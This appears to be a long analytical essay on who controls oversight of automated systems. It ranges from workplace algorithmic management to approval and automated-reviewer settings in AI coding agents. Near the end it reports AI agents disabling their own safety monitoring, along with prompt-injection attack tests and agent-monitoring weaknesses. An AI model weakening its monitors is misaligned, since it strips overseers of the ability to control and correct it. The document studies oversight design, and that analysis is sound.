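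A weight limit could reflect concern about safety or jobs, because heavy trucks do more damage in a crash and many Teamsters drive them. The union's next California bill, AB 33, would have barred autonomous vehicles from delivering commercial goods to homes and businesses without a human safety operator. A driverless van would have needed a person on board to deliver parcels but not to carry passengers. Risk on the road can't explain that difference, but it closely matches the work that Teamsters do.

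The union's safety concerns may still be sincere. A person in the cab can put out warning signs or notice a fire, and no company's driverless heavy trucks have covered nearly as many miles as Waymo's cars. The companies' interests are just as clear, because a truck owner who still has to pay an operator to ride along loses much of the reason to buy the software.

Texas allows trucks to run without anyone on board. In spring 2025 a company called Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with an empty driver's seat. Within weeks it put a person back in the seat to observe, although the software still did all the driving. Aurora made the change because PACCAR, the truck's manufacturer and a supplier whose cooperation it needed, had asked for an observer on the grounds that the vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora said it did not need the observer for safety. Neither the law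 nor a union had required one, and the software had not become less reliable.

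## Field studies of software that supervises workers

Permits and crew rules record an oversight design as approved. Researchers who interview workers or follow a workplace for years can see what happens to the design afterwards and who changes it. Much of this research is about algorithmic management, an employer's use of software to assign, watch, evaluate or discipline workers.

Algorithmic management differs from AI oversight, though both can rely on the same log. A refund operator oversees an AI agent by checking its proposals, with the power to reject them, while a manager oversees the operator by using software that times the operator's answers and reports the slow ones. Suppose a log entry shows that the agent proposed a $60 refund at 10:02 and the operator approved it four seconds later. An auditor can use the entry to judge whether anyone really checked the refund, and a manager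 can use it to rank operators by speed.

Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), in *Algorithms at Work*, reviewed research on such software and sorted employers' uses of it into six mechanisms. The refund examples here are invented:

| Purpose | Mechanism | What it could mean for a refund operator |
|---|---|---|
| Direct the work | Restricting | The screen hides the order history and offers only "approve" or "reject" |
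| Direct the work | Recommending | The software suggests an answer, and the operator can choose another |
| Evaluate the worker | Recording | The software logs every click, pause and override |
| Evaluate the worker | Rating | The software turns the log into a score and ranks operators |
| Discipline the worker | Replacing | Managers dismiss operators with low scores |
| Discipline the worker | Rewarding | Operators with high scores get bonuses or first choice of shifts |

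Kellogg and colleagues started from Richard Edwards's view of the workplace as "contested terrain", where managers use technology to get more out of labour and workers resist. Their categories describe how software can control people, but a company might record errors or recommend answers only to improve the work. The categories are most useful for following a system over time, because a company that already records its workers can start rating them without buying anything new.

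### New uses for tools already installed

Detmar Straub and colleagues followed this kind of change at a Chinese firm that gave its salespeople an AI assistant. According to *From worker empowerment to managerial control* (2025), a summary from Temple University's Translational Research Center, the firm introduced the assistant to take over repetitive tasks and give salespeople more information about their customers. Managers then realised that they could also use it to track performance and enforce compliance. They used it to monitor the salespeople, then to evaluate them, and eventually to replace them. In Kellogg and colleagues' terms, a tool for recommending became one for recording, rating and replacing.

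Straub and colleagues attribute the change to managers' priorities and describe the surveillance, loss of skill and loss of jobs as unintentional. That may be true of the original plan, but the managers chose the later uses deliberately. The purchase is therefore poor evidence that the firm set out to control its staff. A wish for profit could also explain the later uses, because the firm had already paid for the assistant and could monitor people with it at little extra cost. The control explanation would be stronger if sales had fallen under monitoring and managers had kept it anyway.

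*(Un)intended Consequences of AI Sales Assistants* (Monod, Watson-Manheim and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar change at several companies. The assistant was meant to support collaboration but ended up only tracking and monitoring the sales staff, even though its designers had considered values that mattered to them. Monod and colleagues suggest that involving everyone with a stake in the system might have led to a better result. But consultation at the design stage can't protect workers for long if managers alone decide how to use the tool later. The two studies may share fieldwork, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

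In American trucking, a safety law had a similar effect. Federal rules limit how long truckers can drive before they rest. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logs, which they and their employers could falsify. Since 2017 the government has required long-haul trucks to carry electronic logging devices, which record the hours automatically. For *Data Driven*, the sociologist and lawyer Karen Levy studied the change by talking with truckers for years, beginning in 2011, when the government was still proposing the rule.

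The government's own monitoring was fairly limited, but once companies had to buy the devices, they could use them as what Levy calls a scaffold for more surveillance. They began to track how hard drivers braked, how much fuel they used and whether they changed lanes without signalling, then issued scorecards that compared drivers with their co-workers. In *Cyborg Trucking* (2022), an interview in Phenomenal World, Levy also describes cameras that monitor drivers' faces for fluttering eyelids. Insurers use the data too, as do businesses that want to sell drivers parking spaces.

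Monitoring could spread because a legal mandate lowers the cost of adding it. Suppose a device costs $40 a month, and data on braking and fuel are worth $15 a month to a company. The company would not buy the device for the data alone. If the law requires the device anyway, and the extra monitoring costs only another $5 a month, the company gains $10 a month by adding it. In this made-up example, control over drivers increases even though managers want it no more than before and drivers have no less bargaining power.

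The data also changed arguments between drivers and the dispatchers who direct them from the office. Dispatchers used to rely mainly on drivers for information about local conditions and the drivers' own fatigue. With live data from the truck, a dispatcher can dispute the driver's account. Some companies also shared performance data with drivers' co-workers or offered incentives that involved drivers' families.

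However, Levy found that trucking companies sometimes encouraged drivers to break the law so that freight would move quickly. For example, a driver might log time spent inspecting the truck as sleep, and some firms explained how to do it. This suggests that these companies cared more about deliveries than obedience, which a desire for profit explains better than a desire for control.

### One record of the goods and the worker

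Amazon's warehouses show how hard it can be to monitor the work without also monitoring the worker. For *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025), Cheon spent two years following warehouse workers' online communities and interviewed 16 workers from 16 warehouses in 12 US states. Every item, shelf, container and worker's badge has a barcode. A worker who stores a book scans the book and then the shelf, so that Amazon can find it when a customer orders it. The same scans show who moved the book and how long that person took.

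Amazon would need most of these scans even if it didn't supervise anyone, but it also chose to set individual targets. According to workers, a newly hired picker, who collects items for orders, had to handle more than 200 items an hour, and the target could reach 420 in peak season. If a worker scanned nothing for more than a few minutes, the system could record "time off task". One worker said that more than two hours of it would lead to instant dismissal. Amazon could drop the individual targets and keep the scans that locate goods, so the targets are better evidence of its approach to managing people than the scanners are.

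Using the same scans to track inventory and measure workers' speed can make the records less reliable. A worker with ten copies of a book is supposed to scan the book and the shelf before putting each copy away. One interviewee instead did all the scans with a single copy, then shelved the pile at once. This made the work look faster, but a miscount would make the inventory wrong. Another worker printed copies of the barcodes and scanned them in one place instead of going to each shelf, so the company could no longer assume that a scan meant someone was at the shelf.

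A refund log could become unreliable in the same way. If managers rate operators on how long they spend reading, an operator might open each order history for five seconds without looking at it. The log would then show careful checking that had not happened, and an auditor relying on it would overestimate how well people oversaw the agent.

Truckers may have to oversee an AI driving system while another system checks that they are paying attention. When Levy wrote, even advanced automated trucks still needed a driver ready to take over. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely requires them to act, so companies market cameras that detect a drooping head or eyelids and then sound an alarm or flash lights. A deployer that automates its operators' work but still depends on their attention can therefore have an efficiency reason to monitor them more closely.

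### Who can correct the record

Tracking systems also make mistakes, and someone has to decide when a record is wrong. At Amazon, scanners sometimes logged workers out without warning, and a stopped conveyor could lower a worker's measured rate. The worker then had to explain the gap, and a manager decided whether to clear it. The system wrongly recorded one worker as taking an hour's break. She avoided trouble because she got on well with her managers, and she thought others might not have been so lucky.

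One worker said that some managers also recoded employees' hours to make their own productivity figures look better. Cheon and Erickson call managers "context probers" because managers judge whether a low rate has a good explanation. Managers therefore decide what the record says, while the worker, who knows what happened, can only appeal to them. Workers found this discretion less predictable than the software.

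Call centres had a similar division of work before the recent wave of AI. *Artificial intelligence at work* (Woodcock, 2022) draws partly on its author's fieldwork in a British call centre. Once phones were connected to computers, managers could automatically record the number and length of calls, the time between them, breaks and successful sales. They could also replay any call long after it ended. But the company still needed supervisors to interpret the figures, coach staff and motivate them. In an interview that Woodcock quotes, a worker recalled managers banning coats on the backs of chairs and chasing people into toilets to look for phones, and said they could do this "with or without the computers".

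Delivery platforms have removed most supervisors and manage couriers through automated decisions and bonuses. Woodcock thinks this usually works but is a weakness during a strike, when the platform has no managers on the spot to intervene. An employer that wants control may therefore have a reason to keep some human managers even where software could handle the routine decisions.

The effect of software on the number of managers in ordinary companies is less clear. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* cites earlier studies that linked digital technologies to less autonomy for workers and more layers of management, but suggests that the usual rule that larger organisations have more managers may not hold with recent technologies. If companies employed fewer managers after adopting such software, that would count against the idea that managers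 adopt it to protect their own jobs. It wouldn't show that workers had gained more say, because fewer managers with better data might have just as much control.

More recent call-centre research suggests that AI can make the work harder without removing it. *S. Korea* (Jae Lee, 2026) reports on a study that found worse conditions and more emotional labour (the effort of managing one's feelings in front of customers) after call centres introduced AI. One quoted account mentions an extra hour of work after shifts. If the employer does not pay for that hour, its costs can fall while total work rises, so its books would show a productivity gain that did not exist.

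### When following the software is the default

A worker can have the right to overrule software and still find it costly to do so. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 US workers who regularly used AI or other decision software in healthcare, finance and management. They compared who made each decision with who had to answer for it, and found three roles for the software:

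| Role of the software | Who effectively decides | What the worker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant, such as a tool that flags possible problems on a scan | The doctor | Judge the suggestion and take responsibility for the decision |
| Arbiter, such as a loan approval system | The software | Explain its decision to the customer |
| Manager, such as a scheduling system | The software, by default | Follow its output or justify doing something else |

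Bank staff had the clearest mismatch between responsibility and power. One banker said of loan refusals, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it." Others described bankruptcies caused by medical costs or natural disasters, where their experience suggested that the system had missed something important. Staff had few ways to add this information or change the result, so they could not meaningfully oversee the system, though customers treated them as responsible for it.

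In the manager role, departing from the software needed more justification than following it. A recruiting director said that once the AI had made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." A crew member at a restaurant or shop chain compared the scheduling system to a new manager and said that someone visited each week to check that staff followed it. This reverses the usual idea of human oversight, in which people check the system.

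Such a default can make sense when several people's tasks depend on a shared schedule, because a change that suits one person can leave another without materials or help. A supply-chain analyst complained that when one person ignored the system, "it breaks everything for everyone else." This reason applies less well to the recruiting director, whose choice of candidate need not disrupt anyone's schedule.

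An employer could check whether a default is justified by recording what happens when people override it. If recruiters who rejected the AI's suggestion usually chose better candidates, an employer interested only in performance would make it easier to disagree. A retailer could run the same check if its operators can approve a refund with one click but must write a paragraph to reject one. If it never compares the results, it has no evidence that the default improves performance, though it may have chosen the default only by copying the vendor's settings.

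Staff do not always comply. Another crew member said they followed the schedule for a while after each inspection, then went back to their own arrangements. Amazon workers also found ways around their system. If it assigned a picker a route with widely scattered items, the picker might log out for five minutes, let the route go to someone else, and log back in for a better one. Workers also asked a friend at the next station to scan an item for them during a break.

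Cheon and Erickson compare these tricks to the "work games" that the sociologist Michael Burawoy described in a factory, where workers enjoyed beating their quotas and so produced more for the company. Many of the Amazon tricks also help workers meet the company's targets. The tricks give workers some choice over how they work but don't challenge the targets. A manager who sees the targets met might conclude that the software works well, even though workers are meeting them partly by disobeying it.

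### How much say workers want

Interviews can reveal what bothers workers about a system, but surveys better measure how common their preferences are. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,500 US workers how much human involvement they wanted in tasks from their own occupations, on a five-level scale from full automation to essential human control. The survey covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations. The middle level, an equal partnership between person and AI, was the most common preference in just under half of the occupations.

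These answers support neither full automation nor human approval of everything. A worker might happily let an agent fill in forms but want to settle a customer's complaint personally. Woodruff and colleagues found a similar pattern in workshops with 54 knowledge workers from seven industries. Participants often expected generative AI to do menial work under human review, but worried about losing skills and about dehumanisation.

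The scale measures how involved workers want to be in a task. It doesn't cover whether they have a say in who buys the system, who sees its data and who can switch it off. An operator could want an agent to handle nearly every refund and still object to a manager using the agent's log to set pay. As Lee and colleagues point out, the person who works with an AI is often not the person who chose how much autonomy it has. A survey of task preferences therefore can't show whether workers accept the distribution of power around the system.

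Workers also can't object to monitoring they don't know about. Some Amazon workers learned how the company tracked them only from a colleague or an online forum. In a US survey described by Equitable Growth (2026), union members were 82% more likely than other workers to report regular automated assignment of schedules and tasks. Union members may have experienced more of it, or their contracts may have required employers to tell them about it. The European survey that linked employee representation to monitoring asked managers, not workers, so workers' awareness is less likely to explain its result.

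### Safety, training and fairness

The trucking evidence does not support employers who defend electronic logs as a way to prevent accidents, though they can also argue that monitoring helps people learn and treats them more consistently. Levy reports that truck crash rates and deaths rose after the logs became mandatory. Drivers who can no longer stretch their hours by a few minutes have a reason to speed. Many experienced drivers, whom Levy considers the safest, also objected to monitoring and left the job, while younger drivers were more willing to accept it.

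The devices may not have caused the rise in crashes after 2017, since traffic and the economy also changed. Another kind of monitoring, such as an alarm that wakes a driver, might prevent crashes even if a strict clock encourages speeding. But the employers' case for the clock depended on it reducing crashes, and Levy found no evidence that crashes fell. Levy also argues that monitoring distracts from the way truckers' pay contributes to fatigue. They are paid by the mile and often earn nothing while they wait for a load. Paying for that time would reduce the pressure to overwork without monitoring drivers, though it would cost companies more.

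The evidence for training is better. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, a field experiment first published in 2021, found that employees became more productive when a company used AI to generate feedback on their performance, but less productive when the company disclosed that the feedback came from AI. The negative reaction was weaker among employees who had been at the firm longer, whereas in trucking the most experienced drivers objected most. This may be because the feedback left employees to decide how to improve, while the logging device took away a decision that drivers had long made themselves.

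This result creates a conflict between productivity and openness. An employer that cared only about output would have a reason to hide the source of the feedback, and workers could not then challenge the AI's judgement or ask for limits on the data. An agreement requiring disclosure might reduce output, at least at first, but would give workers a chance to correct mistakes.

The warehouse evidence on fairness is mixed. Amazon's assignment system was supposed to spread work evenly among pickers, so a worker who logged out to avoid a bad route passed it to a colleague. Stricter enforcement would protect that colleague. But the system also applied the same hourly rate to small chocolate bars and bulky popcorn machines, which penalised whoever got the popcorn machines. Software can apply an unfair rule consistently, and workers need to see how it allocates tasks to judge whether the rule is fair.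 The chain's crew member could see that one colleague was always at the bar, but not whether the system had chosen that person for speed.

### Whom the researchers could reach

Most of these accounts come from workers, who can describe how a system affects them but can't reliably report why a manager bought it. Cheon recruited interviewees from online communities where workers discussed their problems, and interviewed no managers. Many people refused to talk to her, some because of non-disclosure agreements and others because they suspected she worked for Amazon. Getting access through the company would have brought other restrictions. Lee and colleagues interviewed some managers, but not the executives or designers who chose the systems.

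The samples are also small. For *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 call-centre workers in Britain and Greece, about twice as many as either Cheon or Lee and colleagues. The finding about compliance as the default is based on five people. Each of the three roles that Lee and colleagues identified also came mostly from one sector, so differences between the roles might really be differences between hospitals, banks and other workplaces.

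Researchers often choose sites where conflict is already visible. Levy chose trucking because the government was proposing to monitor people who valued their independence, and Amazon's warehouses were well known for their targets. A firm where an AI sales assistant remained an assistant would attract less attention, so even the best of these studies can't show how often a support tool becomes a surveillance tool. To find out, researchers would have to choose firms that are just buying a system, before anyone knows how it will turn out, and record each later change in who can see the data and what they may do with it. Bernstein went further by using curtains to change what managers could see on some production lines and comparing the output of those lines with that of the others.

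## Records of how AI software agents are overseen

Vendors of AI coding agents publish some of the records that researchers find hard to get from employers. Their usage data show how often people approve or interrupt an agent, and their release notes give the date of each change in who can approve what. But the vendors sell the agents, and they know much more about programmers than about other workers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that nearly half of agents' actions through the company's programming interface were in software engineering. No other field, including customer service, made up more than a few per cent, so these records apply to refund operators only by analogy.

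### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic studied how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when it still asked them to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets Claude run without any manual approval, about 20% of the time, while people with 750 sessions used it over 40% of the time. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user stops it.

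Both can be true because people stop bad actions differently under each design. Someone who approves every action can reject a bad one at the prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt the agent. When the prompts are off, interrupting is the main way to stop it.

Anthropic interprets the extra interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring Claude. They may be, but the figures would be much the same if experienced users watched no more closely than beginners. For example, if people interrupted only when auto-approval was on, and did so in a quarter of those turns, a rise in auto-approval from 20% to 40% of sessions would raise interruptions from 5% to 10% of turns, even if nobody watched more closely. Most interruptions also had little to do with danger. The most common reasons were to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%) and that Claude was slow, stuck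 or doing too much (17%).

Experience may not be the cause either. The auto-approval data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. People who use Claude Code that heavily may have disliked approval prompts from the start.

Anthropic has less information about agents that other companies build on its models. About 73% of these agents' actions appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. A person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, although complex tasks presumably offer more chances for error. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Claude itself classified these actions and sometimes reported that a person was involved when none was, so the true shares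 involving a person are probably lower.

### The default change of August 2026

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the automated reviewer as an optional research preview. In the first week of June, Anthropic extended auto mode to developers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, but they had to change a setting first (Anthropic, 2026). In July, Anthropic removed that requirement (release notes, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.207*).

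From August 14, new sessions on individual and Team plans started in auto mode unless someone had set a different default. Enterprise customers, and those using the programming interface or another company's cloud, still had to opt in, which Anthropic said would give their administrators time to review the change. According to the release notes, Anthropic made auto mode the default for interactive sessions on every plan and provider by September 28, about six weeks later. Sessions still start with manual approval at organisations that have applied Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on individual and Team plans, so the design is spreading beyond programmers.

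In less than four months, auto mode on those clouds went from being off by default to being on by default. Customers who want a person to approve each action now have to turn it off.

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the Claude Code documentation, explains what the reviewer checks. Claude Code first applies any fixed rules that the user or organisation has written. It then lets Claude read files and edit those in the project folder, with a few exceptions. Most other actions go to the reviewer, a second AI model, which blocks those that go beyond the user's request, reach systems it does not recognise or seem to follow hostile instructions in something Claude has read. For example, the reviewer normally blocks mass deletion of cloud storage, releases to production (the live systems that customers use) and merges of code that no person has approved. It normally allows Claude to install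 software that the project already lists and to upload code to the project's own repository.

The reviewer also checks the user's messages, so "don't push" will stop an upload. But Claude Code doesn't store that instruction as a rule, so the reviewer has to find it in the conversation each time, and can miss it if Claude Code has condensed a long conversation to save space. A developer who needs a guarantee has to write a fixed rule.

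Many users had turned off some or all permission prompts before the default changed. By Anthropic's count, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. At some point, 62% of users had used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Almost half of users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some of these commands run without a prompt.

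The new default therefore replaces human review with software review for people who used to read every prompt, but adds a check for people who move from bypass mode to auto mode. The second group could be small, because Anthropic left existing personal defaults in place and, at most, asked people once whether they wanted to switch.

### Who controls which settings

| Decision in Claude Code | The developer | The customer's administrator | Anthropic |
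|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a person approves actions | Can change mode during a session and set a personal default | Can set the organisation's default and forbid auto mode or bypass mode | Sets the built-in default and can turn auto mode off from its servers |
| What the reviewer blocks | Can add rules and replace the built-in ones | Can add rules that developers can't delete | Writes the built-in rules |
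| Which actions never run | Can ban actions in personal settings | Can ban actions for everyone, with no override | Bans few outright, but no mode automatically approves certain dangerous actions |
| When prompts return after repeated blocks | No control | No control | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total |

Developers can override some of the rules an administrator sets for Claude Code's auto mode. In its guide to configuring auto mode, Anthropic separates "soft" blocks, which can have exceptions, from hard ones. If an administrator adds a soft block on changes to a shared database, a developer can't delete it but can write an exception that overrides it. To stop the action even if the developer writes an exception, the administrator has to use an outright ban, which Claude Code applies before the reviewer sees the action. Developers can also require more oversight than the administrator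 does. For example, a personal rule that requires a prompt before every upload still works in auto mode.

OpenAI's Codex, a rival coding agent, gives administrators more power over the reviewer. *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a setting that sends approval requests to a second agent instead of a person, without giving the first agent new permissions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that a company can replace part of the reviewer's policy, and that the company's version takes precedence over any local policy a user writes. A user can override a refusal once, for that exact action. The reviewer then checks the action again and, according to OpenAI, can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

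A Codex administrator can also limit which approval policies users may choose. In *Permission Profiles End-to-End* (2026), Vaughan distinguishes these limits, called requirements, from managed defaults, which users can change during a session. On business plans, Codex can fetch the requirements from OpenAI's servers, so an administrator doesn't have to install them on each machine.

Both vendors let users read the reviewer's default rules. OpenAI publishes its policy with the product's open-source code, and a Claude Code user can print the built-in rules with one command. Programmers can therefore see and dispute much more of the system that checks their agents than Amazon's warehouse workers could see of the system that tracked them.

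### Critics of putting a person in the loop

Two 2026 publications argue that adding a person to the process doesn't by itself produce oversight. Samir Passi is an author of both, so they aren't independent of each other.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". It starts from a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine does more of the work, its operator gets less practice and becomes less able to step in when the machine fails. People who supervise AI agents risk losing both their skill at the underlying task and the habit of questioning results. They may also learn shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes.

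The paper adds that poor approvals could make later agents harder to oversee. A vendor might treat each approval as a sign of success and train its next model on that signal. If tired overseers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, the model learns to write more of them, and the next overseer has even less reason to look closely. This could happen without any developer intending it. The paper presents this as a possible effect and does not show it happening in a particular product. Much of its evidence on lost skills also comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, with less so far on people who supervise agents.

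Their remedies include having people record their own view before seeing the agent's, regular practice without AI, enforced breaks, and planted errors to test whether overseers notice them. They also suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving as much as before. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to evaluate staff.

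In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh list four requirements for oversight: knowing what the system can do, observing what it is doing, controlling how it works and intervening in time when it fails. They found that agent builders concentrate on intervention, and to some extent control, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. In one example from earlier research, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Checking how they reached the answer would have meant reading 7,230 words.

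Researchers at a biology laboratory that was testing agents asked one to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the result fell within the accepted range, and the team found the mistake only when they looked at how the agent had worked.

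Neither an approval prompt nor Claude Code's reviewer is designed to catch this kind of mistake, because the agent deleted nothing, sent no data anywhere and did not need access to a protected system. The figures that vendors publish about dangerous commands, even if accurate, don't measure whether anyone checks the quality of the work. The case comes from a laboratory whose job was to find such errors, so it can't show how often they occur in ordinary use.

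Passi and Singh want builders to make agents' work easier to inspect, and organisations that deploy agents to give overseers enough time, training and authority. Otherwise, they argue, users become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures that others caused. Claude Code, for example, shows a warning before someone first uses its bypass mode interactively, asking them to accept responsibility for whatever the agent does without permission checks. That seems fair for a developer who works alone and chose the mode, but less fair for an employee whose deadline was set on the assumption that the agent would never stop to ask for permission.

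### The vendors' case

Anthropic agrees with the critics that having a person in the approval chain is not enough. It opposes laws requiring a person to approve every action, arguing that they would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. It thinks rules should instead focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively, a position that also suits its commercial interests.

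*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. According to Anthropic, people on Team and Enterprise plans who adopted auto mode also complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. But removing interruptions is bound to lengthen the time between them, and early adopters may already have been the most productive users. The 25% figure also excludes the time colleagues spend reviewing the additional pull requests.

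The safety case relies partly on the trial in which the automated reviewer blocked far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions involved serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for.

A weakness of this comparison is that people may reserve manual approval for their riskiest work. If many do, those sessions will contain more serious harm even if manual checking makes them safer. In Vorwerck's interviews, Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, said he uses auto mode for most work but checks each action himself on live infrastructure. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he said. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production.

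An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether hostile text on a web page or in a file could hijack the agents. It tried 72 attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with Codex's automated reviewer. But even with permission checks off, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the protection in this test came from the models. The result supports choosing a model that resists such attacks, but it is weak evidence on whether software or a person should review the model's actions.

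If software takes over the checking, people depend more on the vendor's monitoring and on being able to stop the agent. ABC News reported two cases in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). The evaluation group METR judged that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested (*Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, October 2026). The Next Web reported that Microsoft's chief executive thinks an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task (*Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, October 2026). That principle leaves open whether this person should be the operator, an administrator or someone at the vendor.

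### What companies say about human review

While Anthropic was removing approval prompts, some of its potential customers seemed to be moving the other way. The technology news site VentureBeat surveys people at companies about how they test AI agents. Among organisations that use autonomous agents, the share that said they let agents make some changes to production after automated tests alone, or were preparing to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

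Different people answered each month, so the two groups may simply have had different views. VentureBeat checked one difference, the share of respondents with the final say over buying AI, which rose from 44% in July to 53% in August. That rise can't explain the fall, because these buyers were more willing than other respondents to drop human review, so having more of them should have raised the August figure. The share of these buyers willing to drop it also fell, from 88% to 61%. Working backwards from the published percentages suggests that the share among other respondents fell from roughly 65% to 50%.

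Chance is also an unlikely explanation for the 19-point difference. About 118 of the 140 August respondents worked at organisations that use autonomous agents. If the July group was about as large, random samples from an unchanged population would rarely differ by that much. But respondents were readers and panel members who chose to take part, not a random sample, and the August invitation might have attracted more people from, say, security teams or banks.

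Other answers in the survey also make a sudden change of policy seem less likely. When asked which kind of spending on reliability would grow most, 31% chose human review in July and 30% in August. If twice as many companies had decided to keep human approval, more might have expected spending on it to grow most. A month is also a short time for so many organisations to revise their plans for the coming year. The survey is therefore better evidence that companies disagree about human review than that they began to favour it in August.

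Companies that want to keep overseeing their agents have a plausible reason in how agents perform. Among respondents whose organisations test agents before release, 61% said that in the past year an agent or other AI feature had passed its tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed. However, Plumb notes that the data don't show why respondents became more cautious.

The survey and the trend in Claude Code concern different decisions, so they don't contradict each other. A developer's agent might run hundreds of commands before its work is ready for release. A company can let software review those commands and still require a person to approve the release, and Claude Code's reviewer blocks production releases by default. The retailer similarly lets small refunds through but sends large ones to an operator.

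### Did control move away from the person at the keyboard?

Under the old default, developers decided on each action. Now, unless they change the settings, a reviewer checks actions against rules that Anthropic wrote and their employer may have extended. Other recent changes also favour administrators over developers. Since October 31, settings that an administrator distributes through Anthropic's servers have taken effect without the developer's approval. Since November 9, add-ons called mods have been able to act without a prompt even if the developer has written a rule requiring one, but the organisation's policies still apply. Anthropic has also moved much of the reviewing to its own servers.

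Developers have kept more power than this list suggests, because they can return to manual approval with a keystroke, even mid-session. The administrator's strongest powers are to forbid auto mode and bypass mode, and both restore the human check. These settings stop workers from leaving the machine unsupervised, whereas labour process theory would lead one to expect settings that stop workers from interfering with it. An employer could still discourage manual approval, for example by setting targets that nobody could meet while reading approval prompts.

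Some companies that removed the prompts also increased central monitoring. Garner Health used its administrator settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Evan Magnussen, who manages its platform engineering, told Vorwerck that letting everyone build their own workflows without telemetry (automatic reports on what the software is doing) "would be very dangerous". The company was confident in auto mode because it had that telemetry and fairly standard workflows. Its employees no longer have to watch their agents for hours, but the company can see more of what the agents do. These records don't show whether Garner also uses the telemetry to judge its employees.

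None of the four tests gives a clear result in favour of control. The driverless-vehicle company Nuro is the closest case for the first test, whether a deployer rejected a more productive design. Its engineers hated approval prompts, but the company thought letting them skip permission checks was too dangerous for security and legal reasons. One engineer, Kai Zhou, began building a substitute that approved routine actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to a person, but abandoned it when auto mode came out. Nuro had turned down the fastest option but accepted a fast one once it seemed safe, which fits the efficiency explanation.

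The second test compares customers who have different amounts of power but use the same technology. Enterprise customers got six more weeks than individuals before their default changed, and Anthropic promised to email their administrators first. Large customers can take their business elsewhere, so Anthropic has good reason to consult them. They also tend to have more complicated systems and more to lose from a mistake, which would justify the delay even if they had no bargaining power.

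The evidence on the third test, whether the design changes when performance does, is mixed. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The efficiency explanation predicts this pattern. But the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months, without jumping when a new model came out. Anthropic concludes that people give agents less autonomy than the models could handle. Trust, habit and product design must therefore matter as well as the model's ability.

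The fourth test compares private reasons with public ones, and these records contain almost no private reasons. Vendors chose what to publish, and Anthropic chose which customers to interview. Release notes give the exact date a setting changed but seldom the reason. An internal message about the October 31 change might show whether administrators had asked for it because developers were refusing security settings or because the administrators wanted fewer arguments.

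Performance alone could explain why software replaced people in routine approvals, since the testers caught so few dangerous commands, but it doesn't explain who should write the software's rules. Having administrators write them could be efficient, because administrators often know better than developers which databases hold customer records, and setting the rules once for everyone saves time. But a developer may know that a "production" server is really an old test machine. Claude Code lets that developer write an exception to an administrator's soft block, while Codex gives the administrator's policy precedence. If performance determined who should write the rules, two vendors selling similar agents to similar customers would have some reason to make the same choice.

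## Laws and union agreements that require human oversight

A law or union contract can guarantee a person a role in the process whatever the vendor or employer prefers, whereas a vendor can change a default setting with a software update and its customers can usually change it back. Such rules can therefore be used to test how power affects oversight design. If an employer puts a person in charge only after a rule takes effect, the rule overrode some preference of the employer's, which may have been for control or only for saving a salary.

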